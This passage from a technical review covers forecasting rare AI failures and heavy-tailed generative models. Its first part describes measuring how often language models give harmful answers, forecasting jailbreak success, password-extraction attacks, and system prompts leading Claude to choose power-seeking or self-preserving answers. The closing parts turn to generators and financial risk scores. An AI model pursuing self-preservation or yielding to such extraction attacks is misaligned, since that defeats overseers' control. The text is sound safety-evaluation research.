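For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests rose from 1 to 56. The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

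The 74.0% is the share of requests that draw at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that are harmful. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of being counted, and one that draws a harmful answer half the time is almost certain to be. The share can only grow with more tries.

The result also depends on the judge, a language model that decided which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never drew a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of being counted as having drawn one. The low share for Olmo-3-7B implies that the false-alarm rate for that model was below about 1 in 50,000, if the rate was the same for every request. The rate could be higher for models that word their refusals differently.

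Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered each model to give harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change with importance weights, as Manshausen and colleagues did for their steered climate emulator. The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the weighted method could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

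The plain estimates are a weak standard of comparison for the rarest answers because they are imprecise. If a request produces 10 harmful answers in 10,000 tries, the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. If it produces only one, the uncertainty is far larger relative to the estimate. Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, this removed 82% of the requests, the ones for which a method that needs less computation would be most useful.

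The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, in tests on two models with 20 harmless prompts for each fault. The savings were greatest where the fault was rarest. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outside testers cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate such a rise, but in plain sampling, the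 rewordings with the highest estimates did draw harmful answers after fewer tries. A developer therefore needs to know how $p(x)$ varies over all the prompts that users might write.

### A straight line through the ten worst scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast this from a small test. They call $p(x)$ the elicitation probability and turn it into an elicitation score:

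$$\psi(x) = -\log\big(-\log p(x)\big).$$

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. A probability of 1 in a million gives a score of −2.6, 50% gives 0.37, and 99% gives 4.6. The score can take any value, so extrapolating it never produces a probability above 1.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. The method, which the authors call the Gumbel-tail method, assumes that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line once $\psi$ is large:

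$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

To find $a$ and $b$, the developer ranks the $m$ test prompts by score and keeps the ten highest. The prompt with rank $i$ has an estimated $S$ of $i/m$, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 prompts gets 1/1,000 and the tenth highest gets 10/1,000. The developer then fits a line to $\log(i/m)$ as a function of score, using ordinary least squares on these ten prompts.

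The forecast for $n$ prompts is the score $Q(n)$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ equal to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives $a = -2$ and $b = -8.5$. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, $\log n$ is 11.51, so the forecast score is $(11.51 - 8.5)/2 = 1.51$. This corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.22}$, or 80%. The table gives forecasts from the same line for other deployment sizes.

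| Number of prompts | Forecast score | Probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.95 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | −0.80 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1.51 | 80% |

In the test, the worst prompt would have drawn a bad answer only about one time in nine. The forecast is that a set of prompts a hundred times larger will include one that draws a bad answer four times out of five. This forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit, because the worst of $n$ prompts has a probability of drawing a bad answer above $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time.

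The line also gives the fraction of prompts that produce a bad answer more than half the time. A probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, so $\log S = -2 \times 0.37 - 8.5 = -9.23$, and $S$ is about 1 in 10,000.

Ten points give only a rough estimate of the slope. For an exact power law, the Hill estimator has a standard error of about 32% with ten points, and a straight-line fit is no more precise. If the slope in the example were 30% steeper but the line still passed through the middle of the ten points, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 64% instead of 80%. If the slope were 30% shallower, the forecast would be 94%. Between these two slopes, the estimated share of prompts that usually draw a bad answer would range from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 3,200.

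The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that if the distribution of the largest of many independent values converges to a limit, that limit belongs to one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel family, $\log S$ is close to a straight line over a limited range. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family here by analogy with the regular way a language model's loss falls during training. They present this as an intuition, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

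### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts per substance, then calculated the probability that the model being tested would respond to each prompt with one particular harmful sentence. Each calculation takes a single pass through the model, so they could check the forecasts against up to 90,000 further prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

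The baseline for comparison is a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Normal-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
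| Chance of at least one bad answer overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth, rising to 86% when the test had 900 prompts and the deployment 90,000. The average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that were off by more than one order of magnitude missed by more than three on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts that used a normal distribution. A forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

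Averaging forecasts from many separate test sets halved the error in the forecast share of dangerous prompts, but a developer with a single small test cannot do this.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt and checked each for a keyword that indicated a bad answer. They then looked at cases where no test prompt produced a bad answer more than half the time but some later prompt did. The forecast gave the correct warning in 75% of these cases, and a developer relying on it would have missed the problem in the rest. Sampling so many answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, which the weighted sampling of Angell and colleagues could reduce.

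The method also did well at forecasting which system prompts (a company's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Its average error in the probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal distribution. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, on questions where no test prompt had yet led the model to choose such an answer, which is where a forecast was most needed. For averages over ten questions, the normal distribution was slightly better.

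None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of prompts requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But the line has to stay straight over the whole range, which nobody has checked. The tests also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. If attackers change their prompts after a model's release, the ten worst scores from an old test may no longer be relevant.

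Angell and colleagues ran a more cautious check with their 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of them to forecast the chance that at least one of the rest would exceed a given probability of harm, and the forecasts were close at several thresholds. But each forecast covered only about 2.3 times as many requests as it was based on, and because the split was random, rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups.

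### Four sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out why such forecasts go wrong. Let $M$ be the number of test prompts and $N$ the number of deployment prompts. Their formula splits the forecast score minus the actual worst score into

$$\text{error} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

The rank term $T$ comes from fitting a line to only ten random points, so it is present even if the true tail is perfectly straight. On average it makes the forecast too high, partly because the forecast divides by the slope, so equal errors in either direction do not cancel. In the worked example, a slope 30% too shallow raised the forecast score by 1.31, while one 30% too steep lowered it by only 0.71.

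The average of $T$ depends on the ratio $N/M$ and on how much the true score rises when $\log n$ increases by 1. It is 0.79 times that rise for a deployment 10 times the size of the test, 1.53 times for one 100 times the size, and 2.26 times for one 1,000 times the size. Simulations with a million trials per ratio agreed with these values. In the worked example, the rise is 0.5. If the true tail followed the example's line exactly, the worst of 100,000 prompts would score about 1.80 on average, which corresponds to a probability of 85%. Forecasts from tests of 1,000 prompts would average about 2.56, or 93%.

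This agrees with Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low. When they used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attack prompts, the overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation. Using more points does not simply solve the problem, because at a ratio of 10 the forecasts tend to be too low once the fit uses more than about 100 points.

The curvature term $C$ arises when the tail bends. For a normal distribution, $\log S$ falls increasingly fast as the score rises, so extending a straight line overestimates the worst score. If the tail gets heavier farther out, the line underestimates the worst score. The remainder covers more complicated shapes. It is large, for example, if the scores have an upper limit that the test did not come close to.

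### A failure type that the test missed

The term $G$ is the dangerous one. It appears when the deployment contains a type of failure that is absent from the test. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 belongs to such a type. A test of 1,000 prompts contains none of them with probability

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1{,}000} \approx 90\%,$$

while a deployment of 100,000 prompts contains at least one with probability

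$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

The ten worst scores in the test then all come from other kinds of prompt. Those scores might lead to a forecast that the worst prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a bad answer, when prompts of the missing type draw one 90% of the time. The deployment will include about ten prompts of that type, and about nine of them will draw bad answers. On the score scale, the forecast is too low by about 4.2, far more than the usual upward bias can offset.

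No choice of curve solves this, because the test scores contain no information about the missing type. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a more flexible tail model would also miss it. A certificate for the same test would at least avoid false reassurance, because 1,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which is 30 times this type's share.

A larger test helps only if it is very large. A test needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including one of the missing type. A single such prompt can sharply change the slope of the fitted line, so forecasts vary widely between tests that include one and tests that do not. The test would need well over 100,000 prompts, more than the deployment itself, for the ten worst scores to come mainly from this type.

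This problem was unlikely to arise in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. One model following one set of instructions generated all the prompts about a given substance, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

It is unclear how often this problem occurs in real data. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to five scores from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The scores included the length of the answer and its toxicity according to an automatic classifier. With 5,000 test conversations and 50,000 for deployment, the forecasts for four of the scores were too high on average. They attribute most of the excess to upper limits on the scores. Forecasts for the fifth score, the total improbability of the words in an answer, were too low on average and varied enormously. Most of these scores do not measure failure, so the result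 does not show that dangerous missing types are uncommon.

### Training the model to be predictable

Changing the rank term requires changing the forecasting method, but the other errors depend on the model. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that the forecast fits it better. Because this retrains the model, it is not a post-hoc correction.

They split a pool of prompts at random into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part. The line comes from the ten worst scores in the test part. For each deployment prompt beyond the range of the test, ranked by score, they compare the forecast $\hat Q_j$ for that rank with the actual score $Y_j$. The forecastability loss is

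$$L = \sum_j w_j\,\big(\hat Q_j - Y_j\big)^2.$$

The weights $w_j$ give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance. Both the forecast and the actual scores change smoothly with the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce the loss.

The random split has to change at every step. With a fixed split, training raised the scores of only the prompts in the test part, which lowered the loss on the training data but not on new data.

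Training can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. Forecasts tend to be too high, so raising the actual worst scores often brings them closer to the forecast. To prevent this, a masking rule discards every part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's risk. A deployment prompt influences training only if its score is above the forecast, because lowering the score then reduces the error. A test prompt influences training only if lowering its score would also lower the loss. An additional loss term keeps the model close to its original behaviour or, in the second experiment below, rewards it for doing its main task well.

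### The password game and the gridworld

The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Its instructions contained a secret one-word password and an order never to reveal it. The score came from the probability that the model's next word would be the password. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were much stronger attacks generated by an optimisation program. With 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the test usually contained no strong attack and the deployment contained about three. Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords, evaluated on 7 others, and repeated the experiment ten times.

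The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. There were 96 test layouts and 1,920 deployment layouts, so again the test usually included no trap-filled layouts. The score was the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it earned. The experiment was run 30 times.

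Forecastability training was compared with two simpler approaches. Direct training reduces the risk on the same data without regard to the forecast. Calibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects the forecast by multiplying it by one constant and adding another. The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared error in forecasting the worst case.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
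|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | under 20 | 6 |
| Direct training | under 20 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | under 20 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical forecast error for the worst prompt fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. In the gridworld, forecastability training had an advantage over direct training only with calibration.

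Forecastability training and direct training both also made the models safer. In the password game, each reduced the worst probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, but direct training changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts more than 100 times as much as forecastability training did. In the gridworld, forecastability training cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5 and raised the average reward by a factor of 1.27, compared with 2.6 and 1.18 for direct training.

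After a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude, these attacks no longer work, so a precise forecast at that level has little practical value. Schwarzer and Niekum also optimised the strong attacks against the original model, so the results do not show how the trained model would withstand attacks optimised against it.

The bigger limitation is that the training data contained the rare failure type. The evaluation used new passwords and layouts, but the same kinds of attack and trap. A developer who already has examples of a failure type can train against it, but the original problem was to forecast a type that nobody had seen. Training also teaches the model to cancel the forecasts' upward bias, which had provided a margin of safety. According to the paper, errors that cancel at one deployment size may not cancel at another.

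The gain also shrank on a larger model. With Qwen3-8B, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.7 with calibration, over three runs. One reason is that the original forecasts were already better, typically off by a factor of about 12. But forecastability training reduced this only to about 9, so the trained large model was much harder to forecast than the trained small one. This comparison omits direct training because there was too little computing time to include it.

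Training can make a model's worst failures easier to forecast without making them less likely. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with one password from a simpler version of the game, in which they switched off the masking rule. Before training, the forecast chance of a leak on the worst prompt was 35%, and the actual figure was 93%. After training, the forecast was almost exact, at 97.8%, but the actual figure had risen to 98.3%.

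## Training generators with heavy-tailed noise

Schwarzer and Niekum retrained their models to make rare failures easier to forecast. Generators of floods or market losses have a more basic problem, because a network with a bounded slope cannot turn light-tailed noise into power-law extremes. One solution is to train the generator with heavy-tailed noise, so that the network only has to preserve the heavy tail.

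### The Pareto GAN

Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto GAN*, trained a GAN with uniform noise on samples from a mixture of two Cauchy distributions. Every value it generated lay between −15 and 15, whereas a standard Cauchy distribution (tail index 1) puts about 4% of its probability outside that range. The GAN's outputs are bounded because the uniform noise has a limited range.

Gaussian noise removes the cut-off but still gives a light tail. Huster and colleagues explain why for piecewise linear networks, which include many common designs. Such a network has a finite number of linear pieces, so its output is a straight-line function of the noise once the noise values are large enough. The network can therefore shift and rescale the noise's tail but not change its shape.

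With power-law noise, this property becomes useful. The Pareto GAN draws its noise from a generalised Pareto distribution with tail index $a$:

$$Z = a\left(U^{-1/a} - 1\right), \qquad P(Z > z) = \left(1 + \frac{z}{a}\right)^{-a},$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If $a = 1$ and $U = 0.001$, for example, $Z$ is 999. Shifting and rescaling do not change the power, so any output without an upper limit also has a tail index of $a$.

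Huster and colleagues estimate the tail index $a$ from the training data before they train the network. If the variables have different indices, they use noise with an index of 1 and raise the absolute value of output $j$ to the power $1/a_j$, keeping its sign. For instance, a square root changes an index of 1 to 2. Training cannot correct a poor estimate, because the network cannot change the index. As in Radial Tail Repair, the resulting error grows towards the rarest events.

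The loss also has to change. Huster and colleagues trained their GANs to minimise the energy distance, which depends on the average distances between samples. These averages are infinite when the tail index $a$ is 1 or less, so estimates from small batches are unstable. Replacing each distance $\|x-y\|$ with $\|x-y\|^{1/\gamma}$ makes the averages finite if $\gamma a > 1$. For Cauchy data, a square root is enough. A distance with an upper limit would also have a finite average, but it would be nearly the same for a large error and a very large one, so the tail would contribute almost nothing to training.

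The table shows the area between the real and generated tails on a logarithmic plot. An area of zero means a perfect match. The first two data sets are real, and the third has 1,000 synthetic variables built from 100 Cauchy variables.

| Noise and loss | Time between keystrokes | Wikipedia page views | Synthetic variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67.8 | 10.3 | – |
| Gaussian | 59.5 | 8.6 | 132 |
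| Gaussian, with exponentiated output | 41.0 | 9.5 | 216 |
| Pareto, ordinary distance | – | – | 197 |
| Pareto, root distance | 21.1 | 4.5 | 28 |

On the real data, the GANs trained on less than 10% of the records, so the test included extremes beyond those in training. Pareto noise had roughly half the error of the best alternative. But on the synthetic data, Pareto noise with the ordinary distance did worse than Gaussian noise. Many of its outputs had a tail on only one side. Huster and colleagues attribute this to the unstable loss, so heavy-tailed noise needs a loss that stays stable when used with it.

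### Student noise in a diffusion model

A GAN uses noise only as its input, but a diffusion model also adds noise to its training data. Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, replaced the Gaussian noise in both places with noise from a Student distribution. Their model, t-EDM, adapts a standard diffusion model called EDM. To make a noisy state from a data point $x_0$, it computes

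$$x_t = \mu_t x_0 + \sigma_t \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\kappa}}, \qquad \kappa \sim \frac{\chi^2_\nu}{\nu},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of data and noise, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian, and $\kappa$ is a random positive number with an average of 1. A small $\kappa$ makes the noise very large. With $\nu = 2$, about 1% of draws have a $\kappa$ below 0.01, which multiplies the noise by more than ten. The tail index of the noise is $\nu$, and the noise becomes Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. All variables share the same $\kappa$, so their largest noise values tend to occur together, even if extremes in the data do not.

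The usual diffusion loss comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct denoising step and the learned one. This has no simple formula for Student distributions, so Pandey and colleagues use another measure, the $\gamma$-power divergence. For a denoiser $D$, it leads to the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| D\!\left(\mu_t x_0 + \sigma_t \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\kappa}},\ \sigma_t\right) - x_0 \right\|^2.$$

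The training objective is the squared error that an ordinary diffusion model minimises, but with Student-t noise in the input, so an existing training program needs only small changes. The disadvantage is that the objective is no longer a bound on the likelihood of the data.

Sampling starts from Student noise. At each step, the sampler moves the state towards the denoiser's prediction and adds fresh Student noise with $\nu + d$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of variables. With $\nu = 2.2$ and 150 variables, the added noise has 152.2 degrees of freedom and is almost Gaussian, so most of the heavy tail comes from the starting noise. In the exact formula, the added noise also grows when the current state is unusually noisy. Pandey and colleagues leave this factor out and fix the spread of each step, as earlier diffusion models do.

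On HRRR, a high-resolution US weather dataset, t-EDM reproduced the tails substantially better than EDM, both when generating weather from scratch and when generating it from given conditions. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) reports a similar result for rainfall in HRRR-mini, a related set of 100,000 samples. With the same 35-million-parameter network, Student noise matched the rainfall tail much better than Gaussian noise. Noise with a distribution learned from the data gave the best results, and it also avoids having to tune the Student distribution separately for each dimension.

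### Stable noise at every step

DLPM, which Shariatian, Simsekli and Durmus introduced in 2025, uses stable distributions. The sum of independent variables from a stable distribution has the same distribution, apart from scale and location. The Gaussian is the stable distribution with index 2. All the others have power-law tails with an index $\alpha$ below 2, so no stable distribution can match data with a tail index of 3, for example.

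DLPM adds stable noise to the data in $T$ steps. Because the sum of the noise is also stable, the state after $t$ steps is

$$Y_t = a_t Y_0 + b_t S_\alpha,$$

where $S_\alpha$ is a single draw of stable noise. Training can therefore jump directly to any noise level, as in an ordinary diffusion model.

Most stable distributions have no simple density formula, which complicates the loss. DLPM avoids this problem by writing each noise vector as a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random, heavy-tailed scale. Once the scales for all the steps are known, every step is Gaussian, and a version of the usual denoising loss applies. The sampler also removes the noise one step at a time, using a given set of scales.

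According to Cherkaoui and colleagues, the original study reported better tail coverage on heavy-tailed data. They repeated one of its main experiments with both their own code and the original code, comparing quantiles beyond the 95th percentile. Neither version reproduced the published ranking of the methods.

### Taking logarithms before training

Tail annealing, which Pachebat published in 2026, keeps Gaussian noise and changes the data. Before training a flow matching model, it replaces each heavy-tailed value $x$ with

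$$\phi(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\log(1+|x|).$$

A value of 1,000 becomes 6.9, and a value of 1 million becomes 13.8. A power-law tail with index $a$ becomes a light, exponential tail with rate $a$. After sampling, the method reverses the transformation. It uses the Hill estimator only to decide which variables to transform, and it transforms those with an estimated index below 4. An inaccurate estimate therefore usually does no harm.

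The name refers to what happens along the path from data to noise. If the share of noise is $s$, mixing the logarithm of a large value $X$ with Gaussian noise $Z$ gives $(1-s)\log X + sZ$. On the original scale this is

$$X^{1-s}\,e^{sZ},$$

which has a tail index of $a/(1-s)$. An index of 2 becomes 4 halfway along the path and 20 when the share of noise is 90%.

For exponentiated output to have a power-law tail, the network must first turn Gaussian noise into an exponential tail. The theorem about bounded slopes still applies to the network, so its output has at most a Gaussian-type tail, and exponentiating that gives a tail lighter than any power law. This is why exponentiated output did not fully solve the problem for Huster and colleagues' GANs.

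In practice, the limit can lie very far out. For a Pareto target with index 2, the map from Gaussian noise needs a slope of about 2,500 to reach a value of 1,000, but only about 2.5 if the network works with logarithms. With a maximum slope of 5 on the logarithmic scale, the network could in principle follow the target down to a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-23}$. However, errors also grow exponentially, so an error of 1 on the logarithmic scale changes a large value by a factor of 2.7.

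Pachebat tested the method on synthetic data with 10 to 100 variables, of which 70% had tail indices between 1.5 and 2.5 and the rest were Gaussian. It was compared with three versions of older normalizing flows for heavy tails, including gTAF, which starts from Student noise. The method's median error in expected shortfall at the 1% level was 20% to 27%, depending on the number of variables, compared with 42% to 68% for the best older method. With 50 or 100 variables, however, some of the older flows better reproduced which variables are extreme together.

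Some tail annealing runs met the paper's definition of a catastrophic failure, although its abstract reports no severe divergences. With a tail index of 1.5 and 10 variables, tail annealing failed in 14% of runs, compared with 8% for gTAF. With more variables, it failed in 2% to 4% of runs, and the older methods failed in 24% to 59%. At an index of 2, tail annealing never failed. The main benchmark did not include t-EDM or DLPM, so we can't tell from it whether taking logarithms works better than heavy-tailed diffusion.

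### Why a better starting point may not help

In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed noise can make the network's task harder. They divide a diffusion model's error into a starting error and a training error. The starting error arises because sampling begins with pure noise, whereas the noising process does not fully erase the data. The training error arises because the network learns from a finite sample.

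They measure both by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a Gaussian diffusion model that adds noise for a time $T$ without shrinking the data, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$n^{-r} + T^{-1/2}, \qquad r = \frac{2\beta k}{2k(d+2\beta) + d(d+6\beta)}.$$

For DLPM with $T$ steps, it is

$$T\,n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)} + e^{-cT}.$$

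Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of variables, $k$ the target's tail index plus 1, and $c$ a positive constant. The symbol $\beta$ denotes the smoothness of the data density in the first bound and of the function the network learns in the second, so its value can differ between them.

DLPM's starting error shrinks exponentially as the number of steps $T$ grows, while the Gaussian model's shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. But DLPM's training error grows in proportion to $T$, because each step can add an error. Cherkaoui and colleagues show with an artificial example that these errors need not cancel. If each step moves 0.1% of the probability to a wrong state from which it never returns, 12% of the probability is in the wrong state after 128 steps.

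The argument depends heavily on this factor of $T$. With 10 variables, 10,000 examples, a tail index of 2 and $\beta = 1$ in both bounds, the Gaussian training term is about 0.79 and DLPM's is 0.46 before multiplication by $T$, so DLPM's would be smaller without that factor. The factor appears because the analysis treats DLPM as a series of discrete steps and the Gaussian model as a continuous process. The artificial example does not involve heavy-tailed noise, so the same accumulation could occur in a Gaussian model that runs in discrete steps.

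DLPM's advantage at the start comes from shrinking the data as noise is added, and again not from heavy tails. Many Gaussian models also shrink the data, including those Cherkaoui and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that the bounds do not show which model has the smaller actual error. The theory therefore gives a reason to suspect a problem, but showing that there is one depends on experiments.

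### When heavy-tailed noise helps

Cherkaoui and colleagues trained DLPM and the Gaussian model DDPM on different amounts of data from stable distributions with an index of 1.7, and averaged the results of five runs. With 1,000 or fewer training examples, DDPM had the better overall fit for 5, 30 and 50 variables. With 10,000, DLPM was better for 5 and 30 variables, but DDPM was still better for 50. This is the clearest support for the view that DLPM needs more data, especially when there are many variables, although the score measured overall fit and not the tail.

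The wildfire results fit the same pattern. DLPM and t-EDM learned a useful part of the tail on the wildfire data, which has only one variable, but neither consistently beat the Gaussian models on 150-variable data.

Researchers have also proposed using heavy-tailed noise to generate more examples of rare classes. Cherkaoui and colleagues tested this by training models on 15,657 small photographs from 100 classes, the largest of which had ten times as many images as the smallest. They then used a classifier to count clear images of the 20 rarest classes among 1,958 generated images. The classifier found 71 in the same number of real images.

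| Model | Noise | Share of the real count | Implied number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Gaussian | 56% | 40 |
| DDIM | Gaussian | 47% | 33 |
| Flow matching | Gaussian | 21% | 15 |
| DLPM | Stable | 11% | 8 |
| t-EDM | Student | 6% | 4 |

The heavy-tailed models did worst, but the counts are small. The classifier also rejected images that did not closely resemble real ones, so a model that produced many blurred images of rare classes would score badly too. The result is weak evidence about floods or losses, because a rare class of photograph is not an extreme numerical value.

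The comparison may have put the heavy-tailed models at a disadvantage. Cherkaoui and colleagues fixed the noise index at 1.8 for DLPM and 2.2 for t-EDM on every data set, although Pandey and colleagues present this index as the main setting for adapting t-EDM to the data. For the Gaussian models, they tuned the noise scale as well as the learning rate. Their network for numerical data was also small, with four layers of width 240, and was trained on 20,000 hours of rainfall. The HRRR-mini experiment, in which Student noise clearly beat Gaussian noise, used a far larger network and five times as many samples.

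Heavy-tailed noise is a reasonable choice when there are many examples for each variable and enough extremes to estimate the tail index. With few examples and many variables, it is safer to start with a Gaussian model, whose tail can be checked and corrected afterwards.

### Learning what happens under rare conditions

Sometimes the user wants the full range of outcomes under a rare condition. A bank may want to know how share prices move when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, reaches a crisis level. Few training examples come from such periods, so a diffusion model has little data to learn the distribution of returns from.

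Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Diffusions*, make this distribution easier to learn by changing both the data and the noising process. They first rescale the condition $X$ and the outcome $Y$ so that each follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. They then use a model from extreme value theory, which assumes that for large $X$

$$Y = aX + X^b Z,$$

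where the distribution of $Z$ does not depend on $X$. The extreme observations then only have to provide the two numbers $a$ and $b$ and a rough shape for the distribution of $Z$. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.4, for example, the theoretical values are $a = 0.16$ and $b = 0.5$.

The diffusion model then learns the distribution of $Z$. An ordinary diffusion model gradually turns every distribution into a Gaussian. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues instead choose the drift, the systematic part of each noising step, so that the process settles at a density $e^{-g(z)}$ close to that of $Z$ under extreme conditions. If $p_t(z \mid x)$ is the density of the noisy values at time $t$, the network has to learn

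$$\frac{d}{dz}g(z) + \frac{d}{dz}\log p_t(z \mid x).$$

Under an extreme condition, the density is already close to $e^{-g}$ and hardly changes as the process adds noise. The second term is then about $-dg/dz$, so the sum is close to zero. A network can learn a function near zero from few examples. To generate an outcome, the method starts with a draw from $e^{-g}$, runs the reverse process for the chosen $x$, and converts $Z$ back to $Y$.

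This slows training, because with a nonlinear drift the training program usually can't jump directly to a chosen noise level. It has to simulate every step up to that level or use an approximation.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues first tested the method on two synthetic problems. In one, the outcome was $10/X$ plus Laplace noise, where $X$ had a tail index of 1. For the most extreme tenth of conditions, a process that settled at a Laplace distribution matched the outcomes better than a standard diffusion model did. The other problem used the two correlated normal variables. They chose a Gumbel distribution for $e^{-g}$ based on the tail samples, although the correct limit is normal. The generated outcomes still matched almost perfectly, so the choice does not have to be exact.

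They then modelled the daily returns of eight technology and financial companies for given levels of the VIX. They trained one model on data from 2005–2007 and tested it on the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and trained another on data from 2017–2019 and tested it on the pandemic years 2020–2021. In plots of the results, the new method matched the tails of technology stock returns in the pandemic better than a standard diffusion model. It also did better at high VIX levels during the financial crisis, even though the training data contained no levels that high.

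The comparison changed the data transformation and the noising process together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The Laplace distribution is light-tailed, so the method does not by itself give returns a power-law tail. Its predictions for a crisis depend on values of $a$ and $b$ estimated in calmer years, and two crises are too few to establish that such values usually work in a crisis.

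## Training and scoring models on the costly outcomes in finance and weather

Heavy-tailed noise makes it easier for a generator to produce extremes, but the costliest outcomes are rare, so they have little influence on an ordinary training loss. The methods in this section instead give those outcomes more influence, either in the training loss or in the score used to evaluate the model.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

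Suppose a bank simulates 100 equally likely outcomes for a portfolio over one day, and the five worst are losses of 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 million dollars. The value at risk at the 5% level is the loss at which the worst 5% of outcomes begins, here 6 million. Expected shortfall is the average loss within that worst 5%, here 10.8 million. If the largest loss were 200 million instead of 20 million, value at risk would still be 6 million, but expected shortfall would rise to 46.8 million.

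To train a model on such a measure, we need a score that is lowest on average when the estimate is correct. Squared error does this for the mean, and absolute error does it for the median. Value at risk also has such a score, but expected shortfall on its own does not. Suppose one portfolio always loses 10, and another loses 20 with a probability of 2.5% and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected shortfall of 10 at the 5% level. If a score for expected shortfall existed, an estimate of 10 would minimise the average score for both portfolios. The same estimate would then minimise the average score for a portfolio chosen between them by coin toss, because that score is the average of the other two. But the expected shortfall of the portfolio chosen by coin toss is 12.5.

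The problem disappears if we estimate both measures together, because expected shortfall is an ordinary average of the losses beyond the value at risk. Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-GAN*, use a joint score for an estimated value at risk $v$, an estimated expected shortfall $e$ and an actual outcome $x$, with losses counted as negative numbers:

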